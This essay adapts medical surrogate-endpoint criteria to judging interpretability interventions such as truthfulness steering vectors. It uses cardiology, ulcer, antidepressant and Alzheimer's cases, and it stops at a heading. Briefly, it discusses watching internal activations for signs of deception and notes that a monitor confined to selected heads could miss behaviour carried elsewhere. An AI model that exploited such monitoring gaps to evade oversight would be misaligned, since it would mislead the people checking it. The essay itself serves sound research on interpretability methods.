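# When a Successful Intervention Does Not Confirm the Mechanism: Surrogate Endpoint Criteria for Interpretability

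## Interventions, biomarkers and what a success can show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Researchers explain a behaviour by proposing which internal parts of the network cause it and how. They commonly test an explanation with an intervention, in which they change those parts while the network runs. If the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts, they take the explanation to be right, or at least better supported. Medical researchers make a similar inference when they judge a drug by a laboratory measurement instead of the illness or death that the drug is meant to prevent. Some drugs have improved the measurement but harmed patients, and medical statisticians have developed formal criteria for when a change in a measurement can stand in for a benefit to patients. Those criteria can be adapted to help judge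 what a successful intervention on a neural network shows.

### A vector that makes a model more truthful

A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, and this running total, called the residual stream, carries information from the first layer to the last. The numbers inside the model as it runs are its activations. Within a layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from some positions in the text to others, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately. A list of activations can also be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. Many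 concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions, in that pushing the activations along one makes the model behave as though more of the concept were present.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used this structure to make models answer questions more truthfully without retraining them. Their material was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They fed a model each question together with a true or a false answer, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token, and trained one small classifier per head, a probe, to tell the true answers from the false. For many heads the probe did no better than guessing. For the best head it was right 83.3% of the time. The researchers then selected the heads with the most accurate probes (48 of the 1,024 in the model LLaMA-7B) and computed for each the direction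 θ that leads from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. While the model generated an answer, they added this vector to the output of each selected head:

α · σ · θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is a strength the researchers tuned by trial and error. On Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, the main score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score is the product of a truthfulness rating and an informativeness rating, because a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything.

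Li and colleagues asked where in the network the model represents truthfulness, and concluded that a subset of attention heads seems to play "an outsized role". They said they did not claim a mechanistic understanding of what the intervention does to the model's representations. But it is easy to infer from "steering at these heads makes the model truthful" that "these heads are where the model represents truth", and researchers still use the design that encourages this inference. *REAL* (2025), for example, ranks the heads by a different method, steers at the top 48, and reports a rise in the truthfulness of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 57.48 to 80.60.

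### Other interventions, and the inference they share

Steering, as in this experiment, means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to shift its behaviour. Editing means changing a model's weights (the fixed numbers that training leaves behind) or its activations at a chosen place to alter a specific behaviour or fact, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activations with a neutral reference value, such as their average. If the behaviour then collapses, the component was necessary for it, at least in that setting. Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state on one input with the same part from its run on another. A researcher might run a model on a question about France and on the same question about Italy, copy one head's activation from the second run into the first, and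 see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes patching, used to locate where a model stores knowledge, from steering, used to test whether a learned direction influences the output at all.

Researchers make much the same argument after a success with any of these techniques. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reduce a long list of earlier studies to four steps. Researchers use a heuristic to find a candidate location, collect the model's activations there, edit them, and, if the behaviour changes as expected, count this as evidence that the location is responsible for the behaviour. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), gives the most favourable version of this argument. If an internal feature is causal, changing it should change the model's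 behaviour predictably, so steering tests whether an explanation captures a real mechanism or "merely a correlation".

It is reasonable to say that a correct explanation predicts a successful intervention, but that argument requires the reverse inference, from the success to the explanation. Whether this inference holds depends on what else could have produced the same result. The survey itself acknowledges that steering may suppress visible symptoms without changing the underlying computation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) is more specific: a successful edit at a chosen component does not by itself show that success grows with the strength of the evidence for that location, that editing there is necessary for the new behaviour, or that the component is the best place to edit.

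### The medical vocabulary

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), published jointly by the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, defines the medical terms. A biomarker is a defined characteristic that indicates a normal biological process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Blood pressure, cholesterol and the amount of a virus in the blood are biomarkers. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive. A surrogate endpoint is a biomarker or other early measure that a trial uses in place of a clinical endpoint, in the expectation that an effect on the surrogate will predict an effect on the clinical endpoint.

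Blood pressure is the standard example of a surrogate that works. The biostatistician Ellenberg (1993) observes in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering it does not in itself benefit a patient. But large trials had shown that lowering it reduces heart attacks and strokes, so the maker of a new blood pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure. Measuring a surrogate instead of the outcome itself can give an answer sooner, more cheaply or less invasively, and with fewer patients.

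Regulators grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale but lacks sufficient clinical data. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical evidence that effects on it predict a specific benefit. Even a validated surrogate is accepted only for a stated context of use, which specifies a population, a type of intervention and a purpose. The working group's entry *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) states that the evidence generally has to include data from multiple randomized trials, and that a correlation between biomarker and outcome across individual patients is necessary but not sufficient. A biomarker can therefore predict very well who will fall ill without predicting which drugs will help.

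### Four claims that one success may seem to support

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts of a system produce an outcome, and how. The proposed mediator is the internal variable that carries the effect under this hypothesis, such as a biomarker in medicine or a neuron, attention head or direction in interpretability. A successful intervention may seem to support any of four claims.

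1. Control: the intervention changes the outcome.
2. Mediation: the effect of the intervention passes through the proposed mediator.
3. Natural use: the unmodified system uses that mediator in the same way.
4. Identification: the mediator is the only place where the system does this work, or it carries the meaning that the researcher has given it.

Blood pressure illustrates the differences. A trial in which a drug prevents strokes establishes control. Mediation concerns whether the drug prevented them by lowering blood pressure or by some other action. Natural use concerns whether high blood pressure causes strokes in people who take no drug. An identification claim would be that high blood pressure is the only route to a stroke, which is false even though the drug works.

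A steering experiment directly tests whether an intervention controls a model's behaviour, provided that the comparison is fair and the measurement sound. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) considers an intervention that makes a model refuse requests. It argues that the result justifies the claim that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

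The truthfulness experiment shows that changing the chosen heads changes the model's answers, but not that the proposed mediator, a variable that tracks whether a statement is true, produced the effect. The experimenters know the effect started in those heads because they made the change there, but a vector that shifts dozens of heads at once may well shift other things too. It could, for instance, make the model answer more hesitantly and therefore repeat fewer misconceptions. Li and colleagues control for the crudest version of this by scoring informativeness along with truthfulness. A subtler change of manner, such as a more encyclopedic tone, could still raise the truthfulness score without reducing informativeness or changing any internal estimate of truth. Nothing in the experiment shows that this happened, but a higher score is compatible with it.

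The third claim is about the natural computation, meaning what the model does when nobody has intervened on it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) moves quickly from a steering result to a claim of this kind. It reports that most of the domain-specific truth directions improved truthfulness when added to a model at one layer, and it describes those directions as "causally utilized by the model". The steering result shows how the model responds to a vector that the experimenters supplied, but not whether it uses the same direction without intervention. Che and Li (2026) explain in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that the two can differ because a large enough edit may recruit downstream pathways that the model does not ordinarily use.

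Che and Li draw slightly different distinctions, between association, control, sufficiency and use. Association means only that a feature tracks a concept, which is weaker than any of the four claims above. Control means the same as it does here. Sufficiency and use are both relevant to natural use. The test for sufficiency gives a feature the value it takes on an input that shows the behaviour and measures how much of the behaviour appears. The tests for use remove that value, or restore it after damage upstream, and measure how much of the behaviour disappears or returns. In all these tests the feature takes only values that natural inputs produce, which ordinary steering does not guarantee.

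Identification is the most ambitious claim because it concerns both whether a representation is unique and what it means. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal need not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one, and that other structures with a causal role may remain undiscovered. Meaning is also uncertain. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common human misconceptions, and Li and colleagues stress that it does not cover every meaning of the word "truth". A direction they derived from it might represent "true", "true where popular belief is false", or a concept that has no name, and any of the three would raise the TruthfulQA score.

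Evidence for one of the four claims does not automatically support the next. An effect can pass through the proposed mediator by a route that the model never uses on its own, which is mediation without natural use. A model can also use a mediator naturally while keeping a second copy of the same information elsewhere, so natural use does not establish uniqueness. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, make the same observation about a sentiment feature, which might predict sentiment, help steer it, or mediate the model's own decision about it. They hold that each of these claims needs its own tests and its own grades of evidence.

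### How far a success should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the step from a success to a hypothesis. In its odds form, with H for the hypothesis, it reads:

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × [P(success if H is true) ÷ P(success if H is false)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of x correspond to a probability of x ÷ (1 + x). The experiment changes the odds only through the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio in square brackets.

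Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on a mechanistic hypothesis, and a true hypothesis of this kind leads to a successful intervention 90% of the time. (The figure is below 100% because a correct hypothesis can fail the test. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable under ablation even though the model uses it.) If false hypotheses succeed 80% of the time, perhaps because the intervention is so flexible that it would work almost anywhere, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125. The posterior odds are then also 1.125, and the posterior probability is 1.125 ÷ 2.125, or about 0.53, so the researcher has learned almost nothing from the success. If false hypotheses succeed only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9 and the posterior probability is 0.90. The benchmark score may be the same in both cases.

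A failure is also more informative under the strict test. It lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.10, compared with 0.33 under the lenient test.

Prior odds of one to one are often generous. Someone who has searched a thousand heads, or many thousands of features, for the most promising candidate should perhaps start lower. If the prior odds are one to nine, a probability of 0.10, success on the strict test raises the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.50, and success on the lenient test raises it to 0.11. Joshi and colleagues similarly warn that, without a precise target, even well-designed metrics risk validating structure that does not differ meaningfully from a random baseline. They add that this problem is familiar wherever researchers test many hypotheses on high-dimensional data.

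The most important number, then, is how often interventions succeed when the hypothesis behind them is false, and experimenters can sometimes measure it. When Li and colleagues replaced the learned direction with a random one on LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 30.5% to only 31.2%, compared with 42.3% for the learned direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar control for a direction that tracks whether a model's answers are correct. Moving from one extreme of steering strength to the other shifted accuracy by 9.1 percentage points along the learned direction, −0.8 along a random direction and −0.3 along a direction at right angles to the learned one. Only the first shift was statistically significant. Such results are strong evidence against the idea that any push of the same size would have worked.

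They count against that suggestion only. "The hypothesis is false" covers many rival accounts, and a control lowers the success rate of only the rivals it addresses. A random-direction control holds the location fixed and varies the direction, so it provides little evidence about whether a different location would have worked as well. Rival accounts that name a different location may have a very high success rate. When Wang and Veitch optimized their edits, randomly chosen heads were often as effective as the heads picked out by probing, and Wang and Veitch conclude that such successes give "little to no evidence" of location. The same experiment can thus make it nearly certain that an intervention controls the behavior while barely changing the support for a claim about location. The value of any criterion that interpretability might borrow from medicine depends on how much it lowers the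 success rate of false hypotheses, and for which of the four claims.

### How the two fields line up, and where they do not

| Medicine | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Steering vector or edit |
| Biomarker | Internal variable, or a narrow test score |
| Patient outcome | Behaviour in the situations of interest |
| Theory of the disease | Mechanistic hypothesis |

The second row has two entries because either the internal variable that the intervention is supposed to move or a benchmark score can serve as the biomarker. A benchmark score already measures a kind of behaviour, but seldom the behaviour people ultimately care about. A TruthfulQA score, for example, is a surrogate for truthfulness in general. Li and colleagues partly checked this surrogate by applying the directions they had found on TruthfulQA to three other sets of questions, where accuracy improved by between 1.5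 and 4.7 percentage points. They name generalization to other datasets, ideally in realistic conversation, as the most important open question.

Trials with surrogate endpoints differ from interpretability experiments mainly in what researchers can observe. In a trial, investigators observe the biomarker and must predict an outcome that may be years away. In an interpretability experiment, researchers can usually observe the behaviour within seconds and must infer the mechanism behind it. The medical criteria are meant to justify inferring the end of a causal chain from its middle, whereas interpretability researchers mostly need to infer the middle from the end. In medicine, an account of the mechanism is useful because it makes the prediction about patients more credible, and a regulator with good trial data can tolerate some vagueness in it. In interpretability, the account of the mechanism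 is often the paper's claimed finding.

Some uses of interpretability do run in the medical direction, from biomarker to outcome. A developer who watches an internal variable for early signs of deception, or who approves a model based on a narrow test, observes a biomarker and hopes it predicts the outcome. The medical criteria apply to these uses with little change.

The two directions lead to two distinct errors. The first is a surrogate failure, in which the biomarker changes but the outcome does not change as expected. In the best-known medical case, heart drugs suppressed irregular beats but raised mortality. The first reason the biostatistician Thomas Fleming lists for such failures, in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), is that the biomarker may not lie on the causal pathway from the disease to the clinical endpoint. The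 counterpart in a network is a direction that a probe reads with high accuracy but that does not reliably change behaviour when researchers steer along it. Joshi and colleagues note that this happened in some published cases.

The second error is misattribution, in which the outcome changes for a reason other than the one given. This happens in medicine too. Ellenberg cites a trial in which interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disease from serious infections, although the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain its benefit did not change. This hardly mattered to the patients, but it would refute a researcher's claim that the drug worked by changing those markers.

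The two errors also differ in how researchers detect them. Measuring the outcome exposes a surrogate failure, even if the measurement is slow and expensive. To detect a misattribution, the researcher has to examine the proposed mediator and the alternatives to it, because the outcome has already changed as predicted. The error may do no harm while people use the intervention only to control the behaviour it was built to control. It becomes harmful when someone relies on the explanation for another purpose, such as monitoring the selected heads for signs of falsehood. Wang and Veitch point out that changes in completely unrelated locations can alter the behaviour. A monitor limited to the selected heads could miss such changes.

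## Treatments that moved the biomarker, and treatments that worked for other reasons

Two of the best-documented surrogate failures come from cardiology, partly because its trials are large and deaths are easy to count. In both cases, the biomarker predicted illness well and the drug moved it as intended, yet more patients died with the drug than without it.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

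A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, and the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which a ventricle contracts before it has filled. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* gives doctors' standard account of the mechanism: extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering in which the heart pumps almost no blood. A drug that suppresses extra beats should therefore prevent sudden deaths.

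The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this prediction in heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. To ensure that the drugs moved the biomarker, the investigators first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient. Patients entered the main trial only if a portable heart monitor showed that a drug worked, meaning that it cut extra beats by 80% or short runs of rapid beats by 90% (Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues, *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, 1995). Of the first 2,309 patients, 1,727 met this standard, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug that had worked for them or to a placebo.

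The encainide and flecainide part of the trial ended early, after patients had spent an average of ten months in it. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on them died that way, compared with 16 on placebo. Moricizine went on to a second trial, which also ended early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it.

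Without the placebo group, the drugs might have looked beneficial. A later analysis of the CAST data found about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths among patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress than among those whose extra beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw only treated patients would have noticed that responders lived longer and could easily have credited the drug, when the response was a sign of a healthier heart. Randomization removed this difference from the comparison because everyone in both groups had already responded to the drug.

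The most likely explanation for the deaths is that the drugs made a later shortage of blood to the heart, called ischaemia, more dangerous. Greenberg and colleagues counted the patients whose first event was a sudden death, a non-fatal heart attack, or new or worsening chest pain. There were 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs seem to have made these events more likely to be fatal without changing how many occurred. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* also cites a finding that encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with non-Q-wave heart attacks, which tend to leave more living but poorly supplied muscle, and by 1.7 in patients with Q-wave heart attacks. Both analyses came after the fact, so they make the explanation plausible but don't prove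 it.

Philosophers of medicine often use CAST to argue that doctors should trust trial statistics over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports an objection from the philosopher Bennett Holman, who sees the episode as a case of massive industry sponsorship bias and denies that it is enough to justify ranking one kind of evidence above the other. The trial itself supports the narrower conclusion that the proposed mechanism was incomplete. Extra beats can precede fibrillation, so the mechanism may well have been right as far as it went, but it didn't account for what else the drugs did to a damaged heart.

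### Raising "good" cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particles. People with more cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) have fewer. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL and into LDL and related particles. Drug companies first became interested in CETP after the discovery that Japanese families with mutations in the CETP gene have very high HDL and reduced LDL, as Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021) recount in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*. A drug that blocked CETP would raise HDL and lower LDL, and so should prevent heart attacks.

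Torcetrapib was the first such drug to reach a large trial, ILLUMINATE, which enrolled 15,067 people at high cardiovascular risk. All took atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9%. The sponsor had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years, but halted the trial after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician notes. Torcetrapib had raised the rate of major cardiovascular events by 25% and of death from any cause by 58%.

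The first suspected cause of the harm was blood pressure, which the drug had raised by 5.4 mm Hg. ACC's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that this explanation did not fit the data well, because patients with larger rises in blood pressure had lower mortality than those with smaller rises. That comparison is not randomized, so it is weak evidence too. The drug had also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium, and the risk of death was higher among torcetrapib patients with larger falls in potassium. The investigators could not say whether the harm came from such side effects or from blocking CETP itself.

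The review *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects cannot fully explain the result. If the theory was right, the fall in LDL should have cut deaths by 25% and the rise in HDL by 75%. A side effect would have had to cancel both benefits and add a 25% increase, which the review considers highly unlikely. This arithmetic is loose, because the 25% increase was in cardiovascular events, not deaths, and risks multiply rather than add. On the review's assumptions, the expected risk is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19 of the original, so the side effect would have had to multiply risk by 1.25 ÷ 0.19, or nearly seven.

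But most of this implausible factor comes from assuming that raising HDL prevents heart attacks. Nurmohamed and colleagues estimate that lowering LDL reduces risk by about 22% for each millimole per litre. Doctors had adjusted the patients' atorvastatin to bring LDL below 100 mg/dL, or 2.6 millimoles per litre, so a 24.9% fall would lower LDL by at most about 0.65 millimoles per litre and risk by at most about 14%. If raising HDL has no effect, the side effect needs to multiply risk by only 1.25 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.45.

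Later evidence favours this reading. Nurmohamed and colleagues report that genetic variants which change HDL alone are not associated with heart disease. Dalcetrapib, another CETP blocker, raised HDL without raising blood pressure and did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. Anacetrapib, which also lowered LDL, prevented about as many cardiovascular events as its effect on LDL would predict. Torcetrapib thus probably failed both because raising HDL brought no benefit and because the drug caused separate harm.

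### The ways a surrogate can fail

The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into patterns in 1996, and Fleming reviewed them again in the Institute of Medicine volume. In the simplest pattern, the biomarker is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. For example, pregnant women with HIV who have fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count, but giving it late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission. HDL probably fits this pattern too.

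A biomarker can also lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. If a treatment acts on that path alone, the biomarker overstates the benefit. Fleming imagines a new drug that lowers LDL as much as an older one but lacks the older drug's useful effects on other blood fats, so the two look equal when judged by LDL. If a treatment acts only on the other paths, the biomarker does not show the benefit, as in the interferon gamma trial, where serious infections fell by 70% but the laboratory measure did not change.

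Finally, the treatment may have effects that bypass the disease process. Fleming puts the CAST drugs in this group. He also describes a trial in patients with kidney failure, who have too few red blood cells. Within both arms of the trial, each 10-point rise in hematocrit (the share of blood volume that red cells take up) went with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so deaths should have fallen by at least a quarter. Instead, they rose by 30%, probably in part because the treatment promoted blood clots.

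These patterns can occur together and hide one another. Fleming considers a diabetes drug that reduces heart attacks by exactly the amount its effect on blood sugar predicts. The drug might still have an additional benefit and an additional harm that cancel out. A trial measures only the net effect, so even an exact match with the prediction does not establish how the drug worked. Likewise, if a steering vector raises a truthfulness score by the predicted amount, that does not establish how it raised the score.

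### Why LDL cholesterol is a better surrogate

LDL looked like a poor surrogate at first. Fleming cites a pooled analysis of 50 trials in which early treatments, including diet, hormones and the first drugs, lowered LDL by about 10%. Deaths from heart disease fell, but deaths from other causes rose, and overall survival did not improve. Statins later lowered LDL by about 30%, and survival improved.

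The evidence is strong now partly because several classes of drug lower LDL in different ways. Statins block an enzyme that makes cholesterol, ezetimibe reduces its absorption from the gut, and PCSK9 inhibitors help the liver remove LDL from the blood. These drugs have different side effects, so a side effect of any one of them is unlikely to explain a benefit they share. The benefit is also larger when LDL falls further.

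Genetics provides a separate test. People inherit variants of the genes for these drugs' target proteins more or less at random, so comparing carriers with non-carriers resembles a lifelong trial. The review by Nurmohamed and colleagues describes one such analysis of 102,837 people, with a check in another 189,539. Variants that lowered LDL through the CETP gene reduced cardiovascular risk by the same amount per unit of LDL as variants in the genes corresponding to statins, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors. The review lists NewAmsterdam Pharma among its affiliations, and the company has an interest in this conclusion because it develops the CETP blocker obicetrapib. Kastelein co-wrote both the review and the genetic analysis, so the review is not an independent endorsement of the analysis.

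Neither kind of evidence is sufficient alone. Genetic evidence has also long supported lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, as a cause of heart disease. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, November 2026) reports on the first outcome trial of a drug that targets this particle, pelacarsen. Among 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high lipoprotein(a), the drug did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events. A few years of treatment late in life may be too little to match a lifelong genetic difference. The result does not rule out lipoprotein(a) as a cause of disease, but it shows why regulators want outcome trials as well as genetic evidence.

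Even LDL, which has a good record as a surrogate with earlier drugs, may not predict whether the next drug will help patients. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter but increased deaths. Fleming calls extending a surrogate to a drug with a new mode of action "bridging", and would ideally validate a biomarker separately for each class of drug. European regulators took a middle course with obicetrapib. They approved it for high cholesterol in September 2026, but the company must still submit the final results of its outcome trial (secwatch.observer, 2026, *European Commission approves obicetrapib*).

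### Inferring the cause from the cure: peptic ulcers

Reasoning *ex juvantibus* (Latin for "from what helps") means inferring the cause of a disease from the treatment that relieves it. Doctors do this every day, often with good reason. If a patient's tremor and stiffness improve markedly on levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, Parkinson's disease becomes more likely, because levodopa does much less for most of the conditions that resemble Parkinson's. The inference is weak when the treatment would also help if the cause were different. Relief from aspirin, for example, is little evidence of what caused a headache, because aspirin relieves many kinds.

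For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, on excess acid. "No acid, no ulcer" was a medical maxim. Cimetidine, a drug that sharply reduces acid secretion, reached the market in the 1970s and healed most ulcers within weeks. The theory had predicted this success. But most ulcers came back within a year of stopping the drug, so many patients took it indefinitely. Defenders of the acid theory could explain the relapses too, by saying that the stomach had gone back to making too much acid.

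In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of nearly all their ulcer patients. This correlation did not show whether the bacterium caused the ulcers or settled in tissue that acid had already damaged. Healing ulcers by reducing acid did not answer the question either, because an ulcer started by a bacterium might also heal with less acid irritating it.

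Relapse rates could distinguish the acid explanation from the bacterial one. Hentschel and colleagues (1993), in *Effect of Ranitidine and Amoxicillin plus Metronidazole on the Eradication of Helicobacter pylori and the Recurrence of Duodenal Ulcer*, gave 104 infected patients the same acid-suppressing drug for six weeks. Half also took two antibiotics for the first twelve days, and the others took placebos. If acid alone caused the ulcers, they should have returned about equally often in both groups after treatment ended. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients given antibiotics and 75% of those given placebos. Within a year, however, they had returned in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the placebo group. The antibiotics had eliminated the bacterium in 89% of the patients who took them, while it had disappeared in only 2% of the others.

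This experiment worked because it held the successful treatment constant, varied the rival cause, and measured an outcome for which the two theories made different predictions. Another trial showing that acid suppression heals ulcers, however large and well run, would have added almost no evidence about which theory was right.

The acid theory was partly right. Acid suppression healed ulcers by reducing acid, so the claims of control and mediation both held. Acid also contributes to ulcers in untreated patients. Treating acid as the whole explanation was a failure of identification. Infection is not the whole explanation either, because most infected people never develop an ulcer, and painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen cause ulcers in people without the bacterium.

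### Antidepressants and serotonin

The serotonin theory of depression also began with drugs. In the 1950s doctors noticed that iproniazid, a tuberculosis treatment, lifted some patients' mood. Researchers found that it slows the breakdown of serotonin and related chemicals, which carry signals between nerve cells. Later drugs, the selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), keep serotonin outside the cells for longer and modestly outperform placebo in trials. These effects suggested that depressed people had too little serotonin activity to begin with.

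Two facts about the drugs fit that inference poorly. SSRIs begin to act on serotonin within hours, but mood usually takes weeks to improve clearly. Bupropion, an effective antidepressant, acts mainly on noradrenaline and dopamine. Neither fact refutes the theory, since improvement might depend on a slow adaptation to the rise in serotonin, and depression might have several causes. But they show that a drug's success in relieving depression is a poor guide to what caused it.

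Moncrieff and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for direct evidence. Their umbrella review, *The serotonin theory of depression*, mostly summarized existing reviews and pooled analyses. It covered levels of serotonin and its breakdown product in body fluids, serotonin receptors, the transporter that SSRIs block, the gene for that transporter, and experiments that lower serotonin. The two largest genetic studies, of 115,257 and 43,165 people, found no link between the transporter gene and depression. Overall, Moncrieff and colleagues found no consistent evidence that low serotonin activity or concentration causes depression.

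Jauhar and colleagues (2023) replied in *A leaky umbrella has little value* that the review had handled parts of the evidence badly, and that the serotonin system is implicated in depression. One dispute concerns tryptophan depletion, in which volunteers take a drink that temporarily reduces the brain's supply of the raw material for serotonin. Depletion seldom lowers mood in healthy people but can in people who have had depression. Critics also pointed to a brain-imaging study by Erritzoe and colleagues, published soon after the umbrella review, which found that depressed patients released less serotonin in response to amphetamine than healthy volunteers did. This is the kind of direct evidence needed, but the study compared only 17 patients with 20 volunteers.

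In *Serotonin function and the mechanism of antidepressant action*, Delgado and colleagues (1990) gave the depleting drink to 21 patients who had recovered on antidepressants, and 14 of them relapsed temporarily. This suggests that serotonin mediates the drugs' benefit, at least in some patients. It does not show natural use, which here would mean that a lack of serotonin had made those patients ill. Similarly, a person with a broken leg may need a crutch, but lacking a crutch did not cause the break. The umbrella review weakens the claim that low serotonin causes depression, but it does not affect the results of antidepressant trials. Nobody has yet found an observation about the cause of depression as decisive as relapse was for ulcers.

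### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

Experts still disagree about drugs that clear amyloid from the brain. Amyloid-beta is a protein fragment that forms clumps, or plaques, in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. According to the amyloid hypothesis, its build-up starts the disease. Genetic evidence strongly supports this hypothesis. Rare mutations that increase the production of harmful forms of amyloid-beta cause Alzheimer's in middle age, and a mutation that reduces production protects against it. For years, drugs aimed at amyloid failed to help patients, but many of them removed little amyloid, so their failure was only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

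Lecanemab, an antibody, removes a large amount of amyloid from the brain. In the Clarity AD trial, van Dyck and colleagues (2023) followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months. Brain scans measured amyloid in centiloids, a scale on which young healthy adults score about 0 and typical Alzheimer's patients about 100. By the end, amyloid was 59 centiloids lower in the lecanemab group than in the placebo group. Both groups declined on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo. Donanemab, another antibody, produced a similar result in 1,736 people.

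Supporters say the 0.45-point difference is a 27% slowing of decline, which could give patients valuable time if the difference kept growing. Critics reply that doctors and families may not notice half a point, and that the drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Some patients may also have guessed from these side effects which treatment they were getting, and this may have affected their scores.

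Gantenerumab complicates the case for amyloid as a surrogate. In two trials with nearly 2,000 participants, Bateman and colleagues (2023) found that it lowered amyloid by 66 and 56 centiloids relative to placebo, about as much as lecanemab had. The differences from placebo in decline were 0.31 and 0.19 points, and neither was statistically significant. If the average fall in amyloid determined the benefit, gantenerumab should have helped about as much as lecanemab. But the margins of error are wide enough that it could have. Gantenerumab also lowered amyloid more slowly, so its patients spent less of the trial with low amyloid.

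Regulators have approved the two successful antibodies, with some restrictions. The US Food and Drug Administration gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed amyloid, and full approval that July after reviewing the clinical results. It approved donanemab in July 2024. The European Commission authorized lecanemab in April 2025 and donanemab that September, but excluded people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who face the highest risk of brain swelling and bleeding.

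The clinical results make it likely that removing amyloid slows the disease a little, but they do not show how much of the disease amyloid causes. A small benefit might mean that amyloid is a minor cause, or that it starts a process that no longer depends on it by the time symptoms appear. The makers of both antibodies have begun trials in people who have amyloid in the brain but no symptoms. Early treatment should help considerably more than late treatment if amyloid matters mainly at the start, but the benefit should stay small if amyloid is a minor cause at every stage.

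## Testing whether the effect runs through the proposed mediator

Lecanemab removed amyloid from the brain and slowed patients' decline, but a drug can do both without the first effect causing the second. The biostatistician Ross Prentice addressed this problem in 1989 with criteria for when a trial can use a surrogate endpoint in place of a clinical one. The most demanding criterion requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

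### Prentice's criteria

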